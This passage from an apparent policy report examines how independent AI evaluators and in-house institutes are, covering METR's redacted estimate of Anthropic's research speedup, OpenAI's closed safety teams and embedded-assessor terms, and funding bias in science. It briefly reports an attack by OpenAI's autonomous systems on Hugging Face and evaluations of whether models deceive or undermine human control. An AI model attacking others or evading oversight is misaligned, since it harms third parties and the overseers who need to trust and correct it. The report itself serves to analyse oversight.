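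Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly prevent a developer from controlling an organisation that evaluates its rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's letter is stricter and rules out ownership by any frontier developer, but it does not specify whether a small stake counts.

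#### Personal ties

Bak-Coleman illustrates personal ties with an invented case. An evaluator once co-founded an AI company with his sister and gave her his shares when he left. Their father has invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator's new organisation. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. According to Bak-Coleman, none of AEF-1's specific questions would reveal any of this. The general duty to disclose conflicts might, but it lets the evaluator decide what counts as a conflict.

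Real ties are usually less complicated, but they are common. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and compares METR with an accounting firm, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because of these ties and partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants.

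Staff also move between companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs a standards organisation called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at a charity that funds AI safety. Some of this is unavoidable in a young field, because few people outside the companies have tested a frontier model. Former employees can also be severe critics of the companies they left. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a worry that evaluators and company staff often share friends and "similar schools of thought" about which risks matter. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much AI safety work.

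Disclosure does little about a shared outlook, since nobody can withdraw from an evaluation because of their general outlook. A better remedy is to use several evaluators who disagree, which the Forum's letter also recommends. For example, an economist who doubts that AI will soon transform research would probably question different parts of a company's risk report than METR would.

#### Donors and future access

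Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's funders keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then set up evaluators. He expects people to reply that some donors have since moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That may weaken the personal motive, but readers can only judge this if they know about the shares. Requiring evaluators to disclose their large donors' stakes therefore seems reasonable, but banning donors with such stakes could leave evaluators more dependent on fees from developers.

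His last objection is that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company now. A standard that judges one evaluation at a time can do little about this, because the pressure comes from wanting future work. The letter's conditions on retaliation and funding address the problem in principle, but a company can choose a different evaluator next time without retaliating openly. Legislation might help. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers by auditors who are financially independent of them. However, Kalkar and colleagues found no authority in the law responsible for approving those auditors, so a developer may still be able to pick a lenient one.

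Bak-Coleman's cases on employment and ownership show ties that the rules miss, but none of them shows that a tie changed a finding. He also treats independence almost entirely as a matter of appearance, judged by what a reasonable outsider would perceive. That is a sensible basis for rules, but it is little help in judging whether a particular report is accurate. METR, in its own conflict policy, which he quotes, similarly asks staff to write down every potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment much less.

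### What an in-house institute could never meet

An in-house institute cannot satisfy AEF-1's condition on control, because the developer employs its staff, houses it and is its only funder. The staff would have to answer "Yes" to the question about working for the company. The institute also fails the letter's condition on ownership. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that its evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The Anthropic Institute's researchers could give up their shares, but they would still depend on the company for their salaries and computers.

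An in-house institute can meet the other conditions. It can have better access to models than any outsider, enough time and computing power, and full disclosure of its staff's interests. The company could also promise it control over its methods and a right to publish. That promise would be hard to enforce, because a unit that is not a separate legal entity cannot sign a contract with its owner. But the company could bind itself by writing a right to publish into individual researchers' employment contracts.

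AEF-1 is meant for outside evaluators, so an institute can fail it and still produce correct research. But officials should not count the work of an institute that fails it as independent confirmation of what the company has told them. For example, if the Anthropic Institute and Anthropic's policy team both report that AI is speeding up research, the government has heard this from only one source.

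### The teams that OpenAI closed

The best evidence on how secure an in-house institute's existence is comes from OpenAI, which has closed three teams whose work overlapped with that of such an institute. In July 2023 it announced one of them, the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find a way to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

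The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported the same month that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and that it never came close to receiving the share it was promised. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its wider research. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

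The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, but set no yearly schedule. It could therefore give the team very little in the first year and say the rest would come later. A useful pledge would include an amount for each quarter and name someone outside management who could check it.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It closed in October 2024, when its leader, Brundage, announced that he was leaving. He wrote that he wanted to work on questions he had no time for at OpenAI, and that the limits on what he could publish had become too much, although he thought some limits were reasonable in a company. He also wanted to be less biased, and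 wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day. OpenAI said that it supported his decision. The team's economists moved under the new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and the rest joined other teams.

Brundage also wrote that OpenAI had offered to support his next project, for example with funding and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because he thought that even support without conditions might compromise his independence or the perception of it. Auditors make the same distinction between actual and perceived independence.

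OpenAI started its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to help employees and the public understand the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The team had six or seven members. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, calling this a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving business, and said the members would do similar work elsewhere in the company. Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist.

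OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement to close any of these teams, so it could also close one to suppress a finding. None of these cases shows that it did. Two of the closures followed a leader's resignation, and companies often rearrange small teams. Anthropic could close the Anthropic Institute in the same way. In December 2026 the institute was about nine months old, slightly younger than Superalignment was when OpenAI closed it.

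### A finding before a share offering

Suppose that a week before an AI company goes public, its in-house institute concludes that the company should withdraw its flagship model because long conversations can lead the model to give dangerous help with biology. The tests before the model's release were too short to reveal this.

Researchers can only make the finding if they are free to look for it. If executives approve each study, they could have turned this one down months earlier for the honest reason that the model had already passed its tests. The share offering would then go ahead without anyone knowing about the problem, even though no one had suppressed a finding.

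An in-house institute does best on access to evidence. Its staff can search records of real conversations and repeat a test overnight. An outside evaluator might never see those records, even with secure funding and a firm right to publish. But the institute's staff may have to compete for computing power with many other teams that have urgent requests.

The company pays the researchers' salaries, and many of them probably own shares that the offering would let them sell. Withdrawing the main product could cost each of them a large sum. This could influence even honest researchers, who might sincerely decide that such a serious claim needs another round of tests, which would take until after the sale.

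Researchers' job prospects can also push them toward caution or alarm. A researcher who hopes to lead the institute has a reason to be cautious, while one with an offer from a competitor gains if the finding is alarming. Executives who learned of the offer could use it to dismiss the result, even if it was correct. Disclosing job talks would therefore protect the researcher as well as the public.

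A right to publish after a 30-day review would usually be useful, but here the review would end three weeks too late. The company's lawyers would also have a legitimate reason for delay, because American securities law restricts what a company can say in public around an offering. However, the same law makes a company liable if its offering document omits facts that matter to investors. If the finding is solid, executives may have to disclose it or postpone the sale, whatever the institute's rights are. The institute's best move might be to send a clear memo to the board and the lawyers, so that they could not later claim they didn't know.

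An institute's protection from closure matters most after the offering. If the researchers have forced a delay, the company can praise their work and still move them to product teams the following spring. California's SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. This might cover the researchers who made this finding, but it does not require the company to keep the institute open.

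## Who sees the evidence and who may publish it

An AI company usually sets the terms for the people with the best access to its systems. Employees can read internal records, but the company can decide which of their papers are published. Outsiders can publish what they like about public models, but they need the company's permission to see anything else, and that permission comes with conditions.

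### Employees

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, wrote a paper with colleagues and University of Washington linguists about the dangers of ever larger language models. They argued that these models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text and produce fluent writing that people mistake for understanding. Google used language models in its search engine, so the subject mattered commercially. That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She said she would arrange a date to leave unless they told her who had objected and why. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says it fired her.

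Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, replied for the company that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He wrote that the authors had submitted it for internal review a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature review.

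The conference's peer reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, signed it with an obvious pseudonym. Google had fired Mitchell the month before, saying that she had broken its security rules. Because the paper is public, anyone can judge whether Dean was right about the missing research. The paper might not have been published if all its authors had worked for Google.

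Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review of "sensitive topics" that year, on top of its usual check for things like trade secrets. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told the researchers behind a study on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The researchers had warned in their draft that such systems can spread disinformation, but the published version instead said that the systems can promote accurate information.

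Google said in an internal post that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raise ethical, legal or reputational issues. Dean said that the company supported scholarship on AI ethics and was working to improve its reviews. A company has good reasons to read papers before they appear, since a lawyer may spot a privacy problem that the authors missed. But Google's policy also brought in public relations staff, whose job is to protect its reputation, before the research began. Readers of the finished papers could not tell which sentences had changed.

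OpenAI faced a similar complaint in 2025. In December, Wired reported that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, citing four people familiar with the matter. At least two members of the economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, who later joined METR, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

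OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded in an internal memo that he did not want staff to avoid hard subjects, but that OpenAI was also putting AI into the world, so people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes and build solutions. A spokesperson told Wired that the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits. Kwon's point is a sensible description of a company's duties but a poor rule for deciding what to publish, since a research team can often measure job losses years before anyone has a remedy. Wired's account doesn't establish that OpenAI suppressed a particular result, and outsiders can't check which studies went unpublished because they have no list of the ones the team began.

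### Academics at Meta

Outside researchers can negotiate better terms, as a group of academics did with Meta before the 2020 American election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics, who worked with Meta's own researchers. With users' consent, Meta altered what thousands of people saw on Facebook and Instagram for about three months. Some saw posts in chronological order instead of Meta's algorithmic order, some saw no reshared posts, and some saw fewer posts from people and pages that shared their politics. The researchers used surveys and activity records to compare these users with others whose feeds had not changed.

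The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. People given a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. None of the three changes tested had a detectable effect on political polarisation.

The academics cited several safeguards. They took no money from Meta, although Meta paid for the studies. They registered their hypotheses and methods before analysing the results, which made it hard to drop an awkward question later. The lead academics had the final say over the text, and Meta could ask for changes only on privacy or legal grounds. These terms gave them more freedom to publish than Google or OpenAI gave their own staff.

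Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. Writing in *Science* alongside the first papers, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not think the project was a model for future collaborations, because it had "independence by permission". Meta had decided that the project would happen. Its staff handled the raw data, which the academics could not see for privacy reasons. They also knew far better than the academics what other data existed, so even a researcher with full control over a paper might not know which question to ask.

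A later dispute gave some support to this worry. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, during the experiment, which temporarily reduced untrustworthy news in people's feeds. The study had therefore compared a chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. The letter did not show that the academics had analysed the data incorrectly, and Meta had spoken publicly about some of the emergency changes. But even with every safeguard in place, a reader who assumed the result described Facebook in an ordinary month could have been misled.

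### METR's work at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to Anthropic. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun to receive this access, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can dismiss its examiners.

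The terms were still clearly better than those for METR's Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluation, whose text Anthropic could edit. METR based that evaluation mainly on scores for 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

#### The estimate of November 5

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was its first major publication after the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, starting on August 12. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

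The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

This figure depends heavily on choices in the analysis. Other choices METR tried gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

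The figure also depends on models that Anthropic has not released, so access to them affects the estimate itself as well as confidence in it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7, and that recent internal models raised it to 1.9. He writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

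METR concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed to the change in late 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no bottleneck to further acceleration.

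#### The redactions

METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz reports that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

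Anthropic's reason is plausible. Describing how it speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which would be dangerous if AI is already advancing too fast. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information in the post, which is broader than "narrow" suggests. However, METR began the work two months before Anthropic announced its October terms, so the two descriptions may refer to different agreements.

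METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. It did so in a published table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted material, but METR says its descriptions cover all those that mattered to its conclusions. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

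The public version of a report can leave a different impression from the private one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could have known how close the estimate was to two.

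The difference mattered because the report concerned an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's framework, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

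#### The survey of 16 staff

METR had reviewed a weaker argument from Anthropic in May 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of 16 staff about how they used the model. METR found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from this kind of survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, about 6% of the sample, as a negative one.

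METR also objected to the reasoning, arguing that Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research and so had neglected the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research before it can replace anyone. If METR had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since shown the model failing at important research tasks, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

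This review also drew on private material, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists as an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey questions. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold them. But readers could easily understand the central weakness, which was that 16 survey answers are too few. If METR had made a comparable mistake in November, most readers could not find it. The May review does show that METR will tell Anthropic in public that an argument has failed, which is a good reason to give its later judgment some weight.

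### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a promise like Amodei's on September 12, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

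OpenAI announced a pilot with Transluce on November 16. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks to study a handful of models and the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

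Each of the four assessors has a different task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI.

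| | METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Six staff for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| What the company can keep out | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
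| What the evaluator may say about the gaps | Whether the company made redactions and whether findings depended on the missing material | How redactions and refusals to confirm statements limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because it will study at least one. If the worst behaviour appears only in such a model, the public will not hear about it from Transluce.

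Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal. The rule guards against publishing gossip as fact, but asking for confirmation also alerts OpenAI to what its employees have been discussing.

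NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said these conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

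OpenAI's procedure for disputes is better than the access it gives Transluce. Transluce can take a disagreement over redactions first to its contact at the company, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, so at least one body outside day-to-day management can compare them with the public version. The committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure, though, and Transluce's terms do not require it to publish anything.

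The protocols also provide for cool-off periods, which usually stop people from moving straight from an evaluator to the company they assessed. A firm rule would address cases like the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment. OpenAI can also ask an assessor to delay publication. The usual reason for such a delay comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw give the company time to fix it before they publish. That makes sense for a trick that disables a model's safeguards, but much less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since publishing it would not help an attacker. Transluce lets OpenAI see its report in advance, but Transluce's summary of the terms includes no deadline for OpenAI's response.

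### Reading a redacted report

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists generally have to trust an evaluator not to lie about what it saw, but should not also have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. She therefore thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible and let readers reach their own view. This would also let outsiders tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity and accepted that some redactions are unavoidable. Six weeks later, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that relied on readers trusting both its honesty and its scientific judgment.

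Readers can still learn a good deal from the redacted report. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, so the redactions probably weakened its public argument more than they changed those conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the hidden evidence changed their minds, which makes the report more informative than one that confirmed their expectations. But the finding was not clearly against Anthropic's interests. A company about to sell shares can benefit from an outside report that its models are improving twice as fast as before, even if it alarms regulators.

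The report gives much weaker support for more exact claims. Readers cannot check whether the hidden evidence favours 2 over 1.3, or whether another team would have interpreted it the same way. They should also not assume that it would look worse for Anthropic than what they can see, because information that would help competitors would not necessarily embarrass the company. Officials who need a more precise answer would have to see the full version. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

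To offer the same assurance, an in-house institute would first need the right METR used on November 5 to state publicly that the company had removed something and whether the conclusion depended on it. The Anthropic Institute has not announced any such right. Without it, readers could not tell a cautious finding from one that executives had softened. The company would also need to respond by a fixed date and limit redactions to stated grounds. Apollo's agreement, for example, does not allow a result to be removed for being unfavourable.

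The institute would have to do more than METR to guard against studies going unpublished. METR's presence inside Anthropic was publicly known, so people would have asked why if no report had appeared. An in-house team can drop a study without anyone outside noticing. It is unclear whether this happened at OpenAI in 2025. If the institute registered its studies publicly before the results came in, as the academics did at Meta, outsiders could see which ones were never published. If a question was too sensitive to announce, the institute could register it confidentially with an outside body, which would later report how many studies never appeared.

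Even then, the Institute's staff would be describing their own employer's redactions. OpenAI has written that outside assessors protect a company against "self-confirmation", and an institute that vouches for its own work runs the same risk. METR already has staff inside Anthropic, so Anthropic could let them check the Institute's most important reports against the full evidence and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

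## Conflict of interest and the effect of funding on findings

A company can influence a report's conclusions without removing anything from it, because money affects which studies researchers do and how they do them. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson, writing about medicine in 1993, described a conflict of interest as setting a secondary interest, such as money, against a primary one, such as valid research. *Subconscious value influences on science* quotes his definition.

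Thompson did not think secondary interests were wrong in themselves. Surgeons need to earn a living, and their fees become a problem only when they affect who gets an operation. His definition describes people's circumstances rather than their conduct, so a conflict can exist even if no biased behaviour ever occurs, as *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* points out. An economist at the Anthropic Institute who owned shares in Anthropic would have a conflict of interest from her first day, and saying so would not accuse her of wrongdoing.

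Secondary interests can also include friendship, ambition and political conviction. *Understanding “interests”* reports that scholars still disagree about whether these deserve as much attention as money. Rules tend to focus on money partly because it is easier to count and give up than a conviction.

### How honest research can favour its sponsor

A company can shift a body of research without anyone publishing anything false. In their paper on the technology industry, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe several ways to do this, starting with influencing which questions researchers study. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but studying it draws attention away from sugar. Similarly, Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing misinformation. This work can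 help, but it focuses on changing users' behaviour rather than the design of the platforms.

Researchers also choose what to compare and how to measure it. A drug company can test its product against a low dose of a competitor's and truthfully report that its own worked better. It can also measure a surrogate outcome that is easier to improve, such as cholesterol levels, instead of an outcome patients care about, such as heart attacks. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins with each other or with other drugs, and all but three reported only surrogate outcomes.

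Researchers also choose how strict a statistical test to apply. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold to measure Facebook's benefits for well-being, accepting results that chance alone would produce up to 10% of the time. The studies of the 2020 election used a stricter rule that corrects for testing many outcomes. One of them found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, which was not significant after the correction but would have been under the lenient threshold. The correction is good practice, and outside academics had the final say over those papers, so this is poor evidence of manipulation. But comparisons of Facebook's published benefits and harms involve results that were held to different statistical standards.

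Selective publication can mislead even when every study is sound. Suppose a chatbot damages its users' concentration, and a typical study has an 80% chance of detecting the damage. If a company runs ten studies, about two will miss it by chance. If the company publishes only those, the published evidence will suggest that the product is safe.

The last method is to choose the researchers, which philosophers of science call industrial selection. A company funds people whose views or methods already lead to results that suit it, and does not interfere with their work. The grants help them publish, which helps them win promotion, and as senior researchers they train students and review other people's work. The field's average opinion can shift this way even if no individual changes their mind.

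A company can bias findings through its choice of researchers, and an in-house institute makes that choice every time it hires. A right to publish does not prevent this, because the selected researchers already want to publish what the company hopes to read. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* similarly argues that the tobacco industry pays for work in order to get favourable messages into print, although defenders of such funding say that academic authors keep final approval of their work.

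### How large the effect is

Medicine has the best measurements of the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored research to favour the sponsor more than other research does. Drug trials usually name their funder and have a clear result, so researchers can sort and count them. The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and colleagues wrote in 2017 for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

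| What industry-sponsored studies had, relative to others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

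A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 studies without industry sponsorship found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The sponsored studies were better at blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment) and about as good on the other standard checks. Cochrane therefore attributes the difference to biases that those checks do not detect.

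A more innocent explanation is that companies mostly pay for trials of treatments they already expect to work. This could account for some of the difference in results, but not for the last row of the table, since a drug's promise is no reason to draw conclusions that the data do not support. The review rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. This is weaker than the "definitive evidence" of bias that its senior author, Lisa Bero, described, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

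Not every field shows the effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgery, of which five found it and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant association in 67 trials of bacteria and related ingredients in infant formula. But 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials had positive conclusions, against 7 of the 11 with other funders. The ratio of those two rates is about 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's figure for results, but 11 trials are too few to tell an effect of that size from chance.

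The funding effect was far larger in reviews of passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews and checked whether their authors had ties to the tobacco industry. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that 94% of the reviews by authors with such ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with about 13% of the others. After Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, industry affiliation was the only factor associated with the conclusion. The odds ratio was 88.4, with a very wide confidence interval of 16.4 to 476.5. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for the research, so most readers could not have taken the funding into account.

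The difference may arise partly because reviewers have more freedom than people who run trials. Trial researchers have to report their result somehow, while reviewers decide which studies to include and how much each one counts. The tobacco companies also had an unusually strong motive and chose their authors carefully. When an AI institute weighs mixed evidence about jobs or security, its work is closer to a review than to a drug trial, so 1.27 may understate the effect of funding on its findings. But the tobacco figure comes from an industry that had no safe version of its product to sell, and it would be unfair to assume that AI research is nearly as biased.

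#### What readers do about it

Readers who know about the funding effect can overcorrect. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying each trial's rigour and whether the summary named a company, a government agency or nobody as the funder. The doctors recognised poor methods, but they also trusted company-funded trials less even when the methods were excellent. Their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high for company-funded trials as for government-funded ones.

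Other doctors have barely reacted to disclosure of industry funding. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that it made no difference to how reliable they thought a trial was. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners. Disclosure therefore can't be relied on to produce the right amount of doubt. This should also worry a developer whose institute has made a correct and important finding, because officials may dismiss it along with the weak ones.

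### The Council for Tobacco Research

The best-documented case of an industry running its own research institute began in December 1953, when the heads of the main American cigarette companies met to discuss studies linking smoking to lung cancer. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, a public relations executive, convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it. They created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005) recounts that they also took out a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, promising to sponsor independent research on smoking and health and to disclose the results.

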